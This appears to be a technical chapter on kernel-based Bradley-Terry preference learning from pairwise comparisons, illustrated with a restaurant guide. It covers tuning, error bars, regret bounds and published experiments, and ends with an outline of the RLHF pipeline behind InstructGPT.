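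Smoother kernels learn faster but can represent fewer functions (Ryzhov, 2026, *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*). Suppose the guide wants a restaurant that loses to the best one at most 50% + ε of the time. Under bounds from Kayal and colleagues, halving ε takes about 4 times as many comparisons with a Gaussian kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a Matérn kernel and ν = 5/2, it takes about 7 times as many for two features and about 28,500 times as many for 32. These are worst-case figures, and a real utility function may be much easier to learn.

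Ryzhov proves a slower rate for a method that updates a Gaussian approximation after each comparison and never refits. With d features and ν = 3d/2, his bound on the final shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/4), while the benchmark for numerical scores is n^(−3/8). Kayal and colleagues' bound for comparisons also shrinks as n^(−3/8), so the approximation probably causes the gap.

The length-scale sets how far apart two items must be before their utilities can differ cheaply. Each feature can have its own. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), a paper on medical preferences, uses 15 length-scales for age group, disease duration and 13 outcomes. It rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and allows no length-scale below 0.05. Since its smallest experiments have only 20 comparisons, such limits matter. For the patient's sex it uses a separate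 categorical kernel, and it combines the two kernels as

k = θ(k₁ + k₂) + (1 − θ)k₁k₂.

The sum makes two cases similar if they match in either respect, and the product requires both.

The same paper fixes the kernel's amplitude because its effect on the data cannot be separated from that of the noise scale. Similarly, multiplying both the kernel and λ by 10 leaves the estimator here unchanged, so it is enough to fix the amplitude and tune only λ.

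### Away from the data

In the three-item example, item 1 beat item 0 and item 2 beat item 1. The table shows how the fit to those two comparisons depends on the kernel. The third column gives the fitted probability of each observed outcome.

| Kernel | λ | Observed outcomes | Utility at 3 | Utility at 10 | Chance that 10 beats 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 66% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34% |
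| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 35% |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 52% |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 10 | 0.01 | 66% | 1.32 | 4.05 | 97% |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2, ℓ = 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 35% |
| Linear | 0.5 | 74% | 3.13 | 10.43 | 99.98% |

With ℓ = 1, the Gaussian utility peaks at about 2.2 and then returns to zero, so the model predicts that an item at 10 would lose to item 2. With the linear kernel, the model predicts that the item at 10 would almost certainly win. The comparisons support neither prediction, because they contain no evidence about the utility beyond 2.

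The Matérn kernel in the table and the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 both give items 0 and 2 a similarity of exp(−2). The two fits therefore agree exactly on all three compared items, but differ by a factor of nearly two at 3. More comparisons among items 0, 1 and 2 would not show which kernel extrapolates better.

The two rows with ℓ = 10 show that the length-scale and λ interact. A long length-scale makes neighbouring items almost identical under the kernel, so a utility that separates them needs a large norm. With λ = 0.5, the penalty on that norm flattens the utility almost completely. With λ = 0.01, the same kernel behaves much like the linear one, and its utility keeps rising until about 11. It is therefore better to tune ℓ and λ together.

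If a trend should continue beyond the data, one can add a linear kernel to a Gaussian one. The sum is also a valid kernel, and its functions combine a linear trend with local bends. Far from the data, the fitted utility keeps following the linear trend, so a search for the item with the highest fitted utility may select one whose high value is only an extrapolation.

### Kernels on text embeddings

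A text embedding is a vector that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content have nearby vectors. With embeddings, the guide can compare restaurants by their reviews without a handmade list of features. When we use a kernel on these embeddings, we assume that restaurants with similar reviews have similar utilities.

That is plausible for cuisine or atmosphere, but less so for correctness. Two chatbot answers about tax may differ only in one digit, which makes one of them useless but barely changes the embedding. Suppose both embeddings have length 1 and their inner product is 0.99. With ℓ = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives the answers a similarity of 0.99, and a utility difference of 1 requires a squared norm of about 50. With ℓ = 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.37 and the required squared norm falls to 0.8. But two answers whose embeddings are at right angles now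 have a similarity of exp(−100), so the model learns almost nothing about one topic from another.

The median distance between items is a common starting value for the length-scale ℓ. But no length-scale can restore information that the embedding has lost. If correctness matters, it may help to add a feature that measures it, such as whether the answer passes an automatic check.

### What the penalty does

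With the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, the two observed outcomes in the three-item example each get a probability of 52% at λ = 5, 65% at λ = 0.5 and 88% at λ = 0.05. The ranking is the same for all three values of λ, with item 2 first and item 0 last.

These data are separable, meaning that some utility function orders every comparison correctly. The penalty alone then sets the scale of the utilities. Each winner leads by 2.0 units at λ = 0.05, by 3.8 at 0.005 and by 5.7 at 0.0005. In the earlier example, A beat B in three of four comparisons, so the data are not separable. The fitted probability that A beats B rises from 62% at λ = 1 to 74% at λ = 0.05, and it never exceeds 75%. Refitting with λ ten times smaller is therefore a useful check before interpreting the size of a utility difference. If every difference grows by a similar factor, the scale comes mostly from the penalty.

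If the software averages the loss, λ has to be divided by the number of comparisons. Otherwise the penalty is too strong by that factor. For the two comparisons, entering 0.5 without rescaling gives 59% instead of 65%, and with 10,000 comparisons the same mistake flattens the utilities. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell, 2025) divides the penalty on a neural network's weights by the number of matches, so that it keeps its meaning as a Gaussian prior. λ also needs retuning if it was tuned with the plain squared length of α as the penalty.

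### Choosing by held-out log-loss

Cross-validation tests each setting on comparisons that the fit has not used:

1. Divide the data into five or ten parts.
2. For each candidate kernel, length-scale and λ, fit the model to all parts but one.
3. Compute the average logistic loss, or log-loss, on the remaining part.
4. Repeat for every part, and choose the setting with the lowest average.
5. Refit to all the data, keeping λ the same on the summed scale.

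Candidtate values of λ should be spaced by factors, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stanford's materials use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to choose λ. AUC measures how well the model's scores separate the two outcomes, but the materials warn that it does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. That makes it a poor guide to λ when the penalty mainly changes the scale of the scores. In the three-item example, the ranking is the same at λ = 5, 0.5 and 0.05, so all three values have the same accuracy. If new readers judge the same two pairs and agree with each original outcome 75% of the time, the expected log-loss is 0.673 at λ = 5, 0.587 at 0.5 and 0.630 at 0.05, so λ = 0.5 is the best of the three by log-loss.

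Small differences between settings may be due to chance. With 200 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The best setting's score is also biased slightly upward, because it is partly due to luck. A fair final score requires a further set of comparisons that were not used to choose the setting.

### Choosing by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability that the model gave to the observed outcomes before seeing any of them. It averages the likelihood over all utility functions, weighted by the Gaussian process prior. The integral has no simple formula, but the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at its mode, gives

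log P(data) ≈ −J(f̂) − ½ log det(I + W^½KW^½/λ).

The first term favours a good fit with a small norm. The second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit many other outcomes. Newton's method already factorises the matrix in the second term, up to a factor of λ, so computing the evidence takes little extra work.

The evidence uses all the data and has a gradient, which helps when there are many settings. A grid search over five values for each of 15 length-scales would take about 30 billion fits. But the evidence relies on the prior and the logistic curve, while held-out log-loss measures predictions directly.

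The three-item example also shows that a few comparisons provide little evidence for choosing a kernel. The two comparisons have four possible joint outcomes, each with a probability of 0.25 if λ is very large. As λ falls towards zero, the probability of the observed outcome rises to 0.27 under the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, and to 0.5 under the linear kernel. The probability is higher under the linear kernel because that kernel implies that both comparisons test whether utility rises along the line. But the ratio of the two probabilities is less than two to one, which is weak evidence for a straight line. Under both kernels the probability is highest as λ approaches zero, where the estimator no longer exists, so λ needs a lower limit or a prior when the data are separable.

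One can average predictions over many settings instead of selecting one. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes both options, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, to compute the average. Averaging is slower, but it is safer when several settings fit about equally well.

We can also use the evidence to test the logistic curve. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell use it, together with a smoothness penalty, to infer the function that turns two players' strengths into a winning probability. In simulations with 1,024 players and 64 matches each, the method recovered four known functions well. They then fitted 11 real data sets in two ways, and the results largely agreed. The five data sets on human games produced similar functions, and so did the four on dominance among animals. The functions for the two data sets on academic hiring were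 more like those for animals. The logistic curve may therefore suit some kinds of comparison better than others.

### What the test must hold out

Stanford's materials recommend splitting the data by comparison, not by item. This is right for predicting further choices by the same readers among the same restaurants, but it can be badly misleading if the goal is to score new restaurants or please new readers.

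Testing on a random tenth of the comparisons barely tests predictions for new restaurants, because nearly every restaurant in that tenth also appears in the training data. A kernel under which no restaurant resembles any other may do well on this test, even though it always predicts 50% for a pair of new restaurants. For the same reason, choosing the length-scale with a random split can result in one that is too short.

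- **Items.** To test predictions for new restaurants, remove every comparison that involves a chosen set of them. If the guide holds out a fifth of its restaurants and readers compare random pairs, 32% of comparisons involve one held-out restaurant and 4% involve two. The guide should score these groups separately, because the first is easier. Branches of the same chain belong on the same side of the split.
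- **Prompts.** Suppose that answer A beat B and B beat C on one prompt. If both results are in the training data, a test comparison between A and C is partly a repeat. All answers to a prompt should stay together.
- **Annotators.** If one diner supplied forty comparisons, a random split puts about 32 of them in training. The model can learn that diner's quirks from the 32 and use them to predict the other eight, even if nobody else shares them. Holding out whole people shows how well the utility fits a new reader.

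We should split the data the same way when choosing λ and the kernel as we do for the final test. Otherwise we would select a model for one task and test it on another.

### Checking the fit

| Check | What to expect | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-loss | Clearly below 0.693, the loss from always predicting 50% | Near 0.693, the model has learned little; above it, the model is confidently wrong |
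| Calibration plot | Favourites with an 80% chance win about 80% of the time | They win much less or much more often |
| Accuracy | Near the ceiling set by human disagreement | Far below it, features may be missing; above it, data may have leaked |
| Comparison graph | One connected network with many links between its parts | Separate groups, or groups that a single comparison joins |
| Order of presentation | With random order, the first item wins about half the time | It wins 54% of 1,000 comparisons |
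| Repeated pairs | Repeats agree about as often as the fitted probabilities imply | They disagree much more often |

A calibration plot groups the held-out comparisons into bins by the favourite's predicted probability of winning and shows how often the favourite won in each bin. Binning by the recorded winner's predicted probability would not work, because the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. Stanford's materials also summarise calibration in a single number, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its size. Small bins make this number noisy. With 20 comparisons in a bin and a true rate of 75%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

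If favourites given a 90% chance of winning win only 75% of the time, their utility leads are about twice as large as they should be. If the other bins show the same pattern, a larger λ may help, or the user can halve all the utilities, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If some bins are too confident and others too cautious, the logistic curve or the kernel is a more likely cause.

The accuracy ceiling can be estimated from repeated pairs. If a fraction q of judgements on a pair favours the more popular item, no model can predict a judgement on that pair with accuracy above q, and two independent judgements agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice in 68% of cases. If all pairs were equally hard, q would be 0.8 and the ceiling 80%. If 36% of pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, the agreement rate would also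 be 68%, but so would the ceiling. The agreement rate therefore places the ceiling between 68% and 80%, and repeating each pair several times would narrow the range.

Those figures come from people repeating their own judgements. When different people judge the same pair, their disagreement includes differences in taste as well as noise. A guide that publishes one ranking for everybody should use the agreement between people as its ceiling. A model with features for each reader could exceed that ceiling without any data leak.

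Connectivity needs a separate check because a model can pass the other checks and still fail this one. Suppose readers north of a river compare only northern restaurants, readers south of it compare only southern ones, and a single reader has compared one of each. Held-out accuracy may be excellent, since almost every test comparison stays on one side. But how northern restaurants rate overall against southern ones still depends on that one comparison and on the kernel. A bound by Pukdee and colleagues on errors in utility differences is divided by a connectivity constant, so it weakens as that constant shrinks. The remedy is to collect more comparisons between northern and southern restaurants.

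An order effect does less harm if the display order was random, because it then favours no restaurant systematically. If the guide always listed the newer restaurant first, the effect becomes part of the fitted utility. An intercept can separate the order effect from the utility only if the older restaurant came first in some pairs.

### Published tests

Kayal and colleagues tested a kernel preference model on 2,563 Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants by 20 users. They used an OpenAI model to compute a 32-dimensional embedding of each restaurant's reviews, and applied a Gaussian kernel to the embeddings. Utilities came from the users' ratings of 1 to 5. At each step, the algorithm chose two restaurants and received the user's preference between them. The baseline was MaxMinLCB, the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues.

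The score was regret, which measures how far the chosen restaurants fall short of the best one. It is the average of the best restaurant's chances of beating the two chosen ones, minus one half. Over 60 runs, the new algorithm had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB, although it explored heavily and did poorly at first.

This result supports the new way of choosing pairs more than it supports the Gaussian kernel, because the baseline is also a kernel method. The comparisons were simulated from ratings, so the test leaves out how real choices differ from ratings. The embeddings came from reviews, which a newly opened restaurant doesn't have. In the paper's synthetic tests, the researchers built some of the utility functions from a known Gaussian or Matérn kernel, so those tests do not show what happens when the kernel is wrong. The new algorithm also had lower regret on the Ackley function,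 a standard test function that has many local optima and does not come from such a kernel.

The 2025 conference version of Morteza's paper reports that his kernel algorithm beat a plain ideal-point method by a wide margin on real ranking benchmarks, and strong baselines on several data sets. Since his algorithm also learns an ideal point, these results support using kernels in preference learning, but don't specifically support the Bradley-Terry estimator.

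Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell report better predictions for men's professional tennis when they infer the winning-probability function. Their model used only records of wins and losses and was accurate enough to overcome a bookmaker's profit margin. It gives each player a separate strength and uses no features, so it cannot estimate the strength of a player with no recorded matches.

To check whether a Gaussian kernel is worth using, a restaurant guide can fit a linear kernel to the same features and compare the two models' log-losses on held-out restaurants. If the losses are about equal, the guide can use the linear model, which is easier to explain because it has only one weight per feature.

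## How far the estimate can be trusted

In the three-item example, the fitted utility of item 2 is 1.22 units higher than that of item 0 after two comparisons, though the two items were never compared directly. Anyone who relies on this difference needs an error bar. A Bayesian error bar covers the differences that remain plausible given the prior and the data. A worst-case confidence set uses no prior and must hold for every utility function below a given norm. With only these two comparisons, the Bayesian error bar is wide, and the worst-case set is too wide to exclude anything.

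### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which also gave the formula for the evidence, treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the fit. Since the posterior density is proportional to exp(−J), the covariance of this Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature of J at the minimum,

H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the fitted probability of outcome i and gᵢ = k(·, wᵢ) − k(·, lᵢ). For a pair z = (x, x'), let g = k(·, x) − k(·, x'). The difference f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with g, so its variance is ⟨g, H⁻¹g⟩. A standard matrix identity turns this into

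(1/λ) [k_D(z, z) − cᵀW^½(λI + W^½KW^½)⁻¹W^½c],

where c holds the difference-kernel values between z and the observed comparisons. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. Newton's method has already factorised the matrix in the middle, so each new pair takes only about n² further operations.

For items 2 and 0, the prior variance of the utility gap is 1.729/0.5 = 3.46. Both entries of c are 0.865 and both entries of W are 0.228, so the formula gives a posterior variance of 2.48 and a standard deviation of 1.57. The estimated gap of 1.22 is 0.77 standard deviations above zero, which gives a 78% probability that item 2 has the higher utility. Integrating the exact posterior numerically gives 79%, so the approximation works well here. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.9 to 4.3, which corresponds to a chance of between 13% and 99% that item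 2 wins a comparison with item 0.

The model also gives item 2 a 77% chance of winning its next comparison with item 0. It is only a coincidence that this is close to the 78% probability that item 2 is better. If thousands of comparisons confirmed a gap of 1.22, the chance of winning would stay at 77%, but the probability that item 2 is better would approach 100%. The 77% also doesn't account for uncertainty about the gap. Averaging over the posterior lowers it to about 70%.

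The Gaussian approximation is poor when λ is small and there are few comparisons. Suppose restaurant A beat restaurant B once, their similarity is 0.5, and λ = 0.01. A's fitted lead is 3.4 units with a standard deviation of 4.9, which implies a 76% probability that A is better, but the exact probability is about 95%. The single win rules out most negative differences but hardly any large positive ones, so the posterior is strongly skewed and a symmetric Gaussian puts too much probability below zero.

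Even an exact posterior depends on the model's assumptions, including that the comparisons are independent. If the guide enters each of the two comparisons ten times by mistake, the Laplace probability that item 2 is better rises from 78% to 99.99%. Ten answers from one diner have a similar effect if they all reflect the same quirk. Resampling diners at random, keeping each diner's answers together, and refitting the model to each resample gives an error bar that accounts for this dependence between a diner's answers.

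The error bar also doesn't account for the chance that the kernel is wrong. With the Gaussian kernel, an item at 10 has a 38% probability of being better than item 2. The standard deviation of their difference in utility is 1.94, barely below the 2.00 it had before any data, so the error bar correctly shows that the two comparisons provide little information about that item. Switching to the linear kernel with the same λ raises the probability to 84%.

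### A guarantee for all pairs at once

Pásztor and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs no prior. Suppose that the true utility has an RKHS norm of at most B, that k(x, x) never exceeds 1, and that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all pairs and at all times, the fitted and true winning probabilities differ by at most βσ, where

σ² = k_D(z, z) − cᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹c

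β = B + ½√((2κ/λ)(γ + log(1/δ))).

Here κ is the largest value of 1/s'(a) over the allowed utility differences, and γ is the information gain, which measures how much there is to learn under the kernel. σ²/λ is what the Laplace variance would be if every comparison were as uninformative as possible. In the example, σ/√λ is 1.71, only slightly more than the Laplace standard deviation of 1.57, so most of the extra width comes from β.

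The proof works with the gradient because the estimate itself has no formula. List each pair in an order fixed before the answer, as (xᵢ, xᵢ'), and let yᵢ be 1 if xᵢ won and 0 otherwise. With gᵢ now standing for k(·, xᵢ) − k(·, xᵢ'), define

G(f) = Σᵢ s(f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ')) gᵢ + λf.

1. The gradient of J is zero at the estimate, so G(f̂) = Σᵢ yᵢgᵢ. If f* is the true utility and εᵢ is yᵢ minus its true probability, then G(f̂) − G(f*) = Σᵢ εᵢgᵢ − λf*.
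2. Each εᵢ averages zero given everything that happened before it. A concentration inequality therefore limits the sum of εᵢgᵢ. Measured relative to V = λκI + Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, its size is at most ½√(2γ + 2 log(1/δ)) at all times, with probability 1 − δ. The penalty term adds at most B√(λ/κ).
3. The slope of s is at least 1/κ, so a large error in f̂ would produce a large difference between G(f̂) and G(f*). The error is at most κ times the limit from step 2.
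4. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts this limit into one on the utility difference for any pair. Since the slope of s is at most 1/4, it also limits the error in the probability.

Step 2 allows each pair to depend on earlier answers, which matters when an algorithm chooses the questions. It also limits the error of the whole function, so the guarantee holds for all pairs at once.

With B = 1 in the three-item example, utilities lie between −1 and 1, their differences are at most 2, and κ is 9.5. At the 95% level, with an information gain of 0.15 from the two observed comparisons, β is 6.5, σ is 1.21, and the half-width is 7.8. A probability can be wrong by at most 1, so the guarantee rules out no possible error.

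Part of the excess comes from two doublings in the proof. The first comes from moving estimates with a norm above B back to an allowed function, and the second extends the bound to every function in the confidence set rather than just its centre. The estimate here has a norm of 0.93, so neither doubling is needed. Without them the half-width is a quarter as large, about 2.0, which is still too wide to exclude anything.

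Kayal and colleagues prove a narrower interval for a single pair, on the condition that the choice of comparisons did not depend on the answers. It has no γ in it:

β = ¼ [B + ½√((2κ/λ) log(2/δ))].

This is the more relevant result for a fixed dataset, such as one in which a guide drew all its pairs at random in advance. The table compares the intervals at the 95% level. Its last column is for the case where readers repeatedly judged only items 2 and 0.

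| Interval | Half-width after the two comparisons | Comparisons needed for a half-width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pásztor and colleagues, as stated | 7.8 | about 44,000 |
| The same proof without the two doublings | 2.0 | about 2,300 |
| Kayal and colleagues | 2.1 | about 1,400 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.4 | under 100 |

The rows give different guarantees, and some of the gap arises because a stronger guarantee needs more data. But a guide that waited for the worst-case bound to become useful would collect hundreds of times more data than it needs to decide about one pair. The Laplace interval is the practical choice, provided that it is well calibrated on held-out comparisons.

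### Why κ hurts

For the logistic function, 1/s'(a) = exp(a) + 2 + exp(−a). This equals 4 when two items have the same utility, about 9.5 when their utilities differ by 2, and about 150 when they differ by 5. Kayal and colleagues give an example where utilities lie between −5 and 5, so differences can reach 10 and κ exceeds 22,000.

The logistic curve is almost flat when the difference in utility is large. An item whose utility is 9 units higher than its rival's loses about once in 8,100 comparisons, and one whose utility is 10 units higher loses about once in 22,000. Distinguishing a difference of 9 from a difference of 10 therefore takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

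Step 3 of the proof treats every comparison as if it were this uninformative, even one between two equal items. When there are many comparisons of the same pair, the half-width is roughly

κ√((γ + log(1/δ))/(2n)),

so the number of comparisons needed grows as κ². With κ at 22,000, the 44,000 comparisons in the table would become nearly 300 billion. The Laplace approximation avoids this because it gives each comparison its own fitted curvature, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Lopsided comparisons then count for little, and close ones count in full.

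### Information gain

The information gain over n comparisons is

γ = the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/(λκ)),

where the maximum is over all choices of n pairs and K is the Gram matrix of those pairs. If the answers were numbers with Gaussian noise of variance λκ, this would be the most that n answers could reveal about the utility function.

The determinant is large when the comparisons are unrelated. In the three-item example, repeating the comparison between items 2 and 0 a thousand times gives ½ log det(I + K/(λκ)) = 2.9. A thousand unrelated comparisons, with the same diagonal entries in K but zeros elsewhere, would give 155. A kernel with a small γ makes comparisons overlap, so further comparisons soon add little new information.

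Kayal and colleagues cite the following growth rates for d features, ignoring constants and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithms:

| Kernel | Growth of γ |
|---|---|
| Linear | d log n |
| Gaussian | (log n)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) |

With two features and ν = 5/2, the Matérn rate is n^0.29. With 32 features it is n^0.86, almost as fast as if no two comparisons overlapped. When there are many features, the Gaussian rate of (log n)^(d+1) is better only at unrealistically large sample sizes. With 32 features and 2,000 comparisons it is about 10²⁹, too large to be a useful bound because γ grows at most in proportion to n.

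### Choosing which pair to ask about next

Error bars also help to choose the next comparison. If the goal is only to find the best restaurant, another comparison between two poor ones is wasted, even if their order is uncertain. But always comparing the current favourites is risky, because an early fluke may have given a better restaurant a low estimate.

*MaxInP* selects the pair with the largest σ among items that could still be the best. Pásztor and colleagues propose MaxMinLCB, which chooses the pair through a game between a leader and a follower. For each pair, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that the leader's item wins. The leader picks the item whose lowest bound across opponents is highest, and the follower picks the opponent that gives that lowest bound.

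The width of the error bars, set by β, strongly affects which pair MaxMinLCB chooses. In the three-item example, with β at 0.1, it pairs item 2 with itself and learns nothing. At 0.25 it compares items 2 and 1, and at 1 it compares items 2 and 0. At the theorem's value of 6.5, the error bars outweigh the estimates, and item 1 becomes the leader only because its comparisons are less uncertain.

Kayal and colleagues divide the comparisons into rounds of growing size, such as 45, 300, 775 and 880 for a total of 2,000. Within a round, the algorithm always queries the remaining pair with the largest σ. At the end of the round, it fits the model to that round's answers and drops every item that another item beats with high confidence. Because σ does not depend on the answers, the narrower interval without γ applies. Later rounds contain only close contests, where κ is small.

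*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* introduces GINOP, which chooses both items in one step by maximising

f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x'),

where ω measures the uncertainty about the difference between the two items. The first two terms favour good items, and ω favours items that are worth comparing. For kernels, ω is proportional to the Laplace standard deviation. If the multiplier is below 0.57, the rule pairs item 2 with itself in the three-item example. Between 0.57 and 1.22 it asks about items 2 and 1, and above 1.22 about items 2 and 0.

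### Regret bounds

Researchers judge these rules by cumulative regret. The regret at each step is the best item's average chance of beating the two chosen items, minus one half, and cumulative regret is the sum over all n steps. Choosing the best item twice at every step gives a total of zero. The total can never exceed n/2, so a bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than n.

Some papers measure regret in utility instead of probability. If utilities differ by at most 10, this changes the total by a factor between 4 and 20 but does not affect how fast it grows. The table gives four published bounds without constants and logarithmic factors. The last two columns apply them to a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2.

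| Work | Bound | Two features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | (γn)^(3/4) | n^0.96 | no useful bound |
| Pásztor and colleagues | γκ²√n | κ²n^0.79 | no useful bound |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(γn) | n^0.64 | n^0.93 |
| *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* | γ√n + κγ³ | n^0.79 + κn^0.86 | no useful bound |

All four assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the utility has a limited norm in the RKHS of a known kernel. Pásztor and colleagues also assume that the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero. Their bound grows more slowly than n for Matérn kernels only if d is less than 2ν, which means at most four features when ν = 5/2, but they state the result without this condition. The factor κ² also seriously weakens the bound. It is about 90 even with κ = 9.5, so at 2,000 comparisons the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, n/2, unless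 γ is below about 0.25.

Kayal and colleagues prove the best rate, which does not depend on κ. Their theorem requires a finite set of items and a number of comparisons fixed in advance. That number must exceed a threshold that does depend on κ, because the first round must be long enough to remove all the clearly inferior items. With 275 restaurants, a Gaussian kernel, B = 1, λ = 0.5, κ = 9.5 and a 95% level, the threshold calculated from their formula is roughly 4 billion comparisons or more. The theorem shows what is possible in the long run, but it does not explain why the algorithm did well in tests with far fewer comparisons.

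The bound in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* follows from a general theorem that also covers utilities outside any RKHS, and it does not require a finite set of items. For kernels, its main term is √γ times that of Kayal and colleagues. The paper describes κγ³ as a lower-order term. This is correct for linear and Gaussian kernels, but with a Matérn kernel γ³ outgrows γ√n whenever γ grows faster than n^(1/4), which happens at ν = 5/2 with as few as two features. The paper also computes γ with a λ that shrinks as 1/n², which makes γ grow faster for Matérn kernels than the table assumes.

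### Are comparisons as informative as scores?

Kayal and colleagues base their claim that comparisons are about as efficient as scores on their upper bound for comparisons, which matches the best known rate for scores. For Matérn kernels, the upper bound also matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that Scarlett and colleagues proved for scores in 2017.

Kayal and colleagues warn that this match is not a formal proof. Reporting which of two items has the higher noisy score gives a comparison, so a method that needs m comparisons could run on 2m scores. Therefore m must be at least half the minimum number of scores needed. But these comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model only if the scores have Gumbel noise, and the 2017 lower bound assumes Gaussian noise.

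A comparison carries less information about the difference between two items as that difference grows. With standard Gumbel noise, two scores, one for each item, together carry a Fisher information of 1/2 about the difference. A comparison carries s'(a), where a is the true difference. That is 50% of the information in the scores if the items are level, 21% at a difference of 2, 1.3% at a difference of 5 and 0.01% at a difference of 10.

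Comparisons are therefore nearly as good as scores for separating close rivals. An algorithm that soon discards weak items mostly compares close rivals, which is why κ can disappear from the leading term of its regret. Comparisons are much less informative than scores in a fixed record of mostly one-sided contests. They will still predict the favourites correctly, but not show how far ahead the favourites are.

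The calculation also assumes that people score and compare with the same underlying noise. Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that people often compare more accurately than they score, so comparisons may do better in practice than these percentages indicate.

### Experiments

Pásztor and colleagues tested the logistic loss against least squares on seven standard test functions, with values rescaled to between −3 and 3. At each step, the algorithm picked the item with the highest optimistic estimate from a grid of 100 points and received a yes-or-no answer, where the probability of yes was s(f(x)). Both versions used a Gaussian kernel, with settings tuned separately for each, and the researchers set β to 1 instead of using the theorem's value. The table gives the total regret after 2,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors.

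| Test function | Logistic loss | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 24.0 ± 1.5 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 8.9 ± 0.3 | 26.1 ± 0.9 |
| Hölder | 57.4 ± 10.2 | 150.4 ± 9.6 |
| Matyas | 36.6 ± 8.8 | 50.2 ± 2.1 |
| Eggholder | 167.1 ± 31.3 | 152.3 ± 4.3 |
| Branin | 75.2 ± 17.5 | 44.8 ± 2.8 |
| Michalewicz | 283.9 ± 3.6 | 175.5 ± 2.9 |

The logistic loss was clearly better on Ackley, Rosenbrock and Hölder, and least squares was clearly better on Michalewicz. The other three differences were less than two standard errors. The paper's main text shows only the Ackley result, which makes the logistic loss's advantage look more general than it is.

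On the Ackley function, a method that learned about each item separately had a regret of 480, so sharing information through the kernel helped much more than the choice of loss. A linear model had a regret of 1,810.3, the largest total possible, which means it chose the worst item at every step. A linear utility always has its maximum at an edge of the range, but the Ackley function peaks in the middle.

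For comparisons between pairs, the researchers gave six selection rules the same confidence sets, so that only the choice of questions differed.

| Rule | How it chooses the pair | Regret on Ackley | Regret on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | Leader against its most dangerous challenger | 56 ± 2 | 175 ± 22 |
| MultiSBM | An item from the previous pair against the most promising challenger | 65 ± 0.5 | 199 ± 25 |
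| Doubler | A random earlier choice against the most promising challenger | 72 ± 2 | 263 ± 28 |
| RUCB | A random plausible winner against the most promising challenger | 84 ± 0.7 | 214 ± 22 |
| IDS | The current favourite against an informative challenger | 111 ± 9 | 255 ± 22 |
| MaxInP | The most uncertain pair of plausible winners | 120 ± 1 | 409 ± 15 |

MaxMinLCB did best on Ackley, Eggholder and Michalewicz, which have many local optima or steep slopes. MultiSBM did best on Branin, Matyas and Rosenbrock, and IDS did best on Hölder. MaxInP did worst on Ackley and Yelp because it keeps exploring pairs only because they are uncertain.

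The Yelp test used the same data on 275 Philadelphia restaurants and 20 users as Kayal and colleagues' later test. The algorithm learned each user's tastes separately. MaxMinLCB's regret of 175 over 2,000 steps means a user's favourite would have beaten the restaurants it chose about 59% of the time on average. Its regret was 24 lower than MultiSBM's, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 33 if the runs were independent.

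The reviews cover fewer than half of the 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant. The researchers filled in the missing ratings by collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating from those of similar users. They then simulated the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, so the simulated choices follow the logistic curve by construction.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* reports a newer test on the Ackley function, with a Matérn kernel, 30 items, 2,000 comparisons and 20 runs. GINOP had the lowest regret, Kayal and colleagues' algorithm came close, and MaxMinLCB and Xu and colleagues' algorithm did worse. Thirty items form only 435 pairs, so an algorithm could have compared every pair four times. The test therefore gives little evidence about problems in which most pairs are never compared.

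## The same estimator in reinforcement learning from human feedback

A company that trains a chatbot wants a utility function for answers mainly so that it can teach the chatbot to write better ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in stages, one of which fits the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

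1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and a language model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a number that predicts these rankings.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers to about 31,000 prompts scored highly on the reward model. A penalty kept it close to the model from the first stage.

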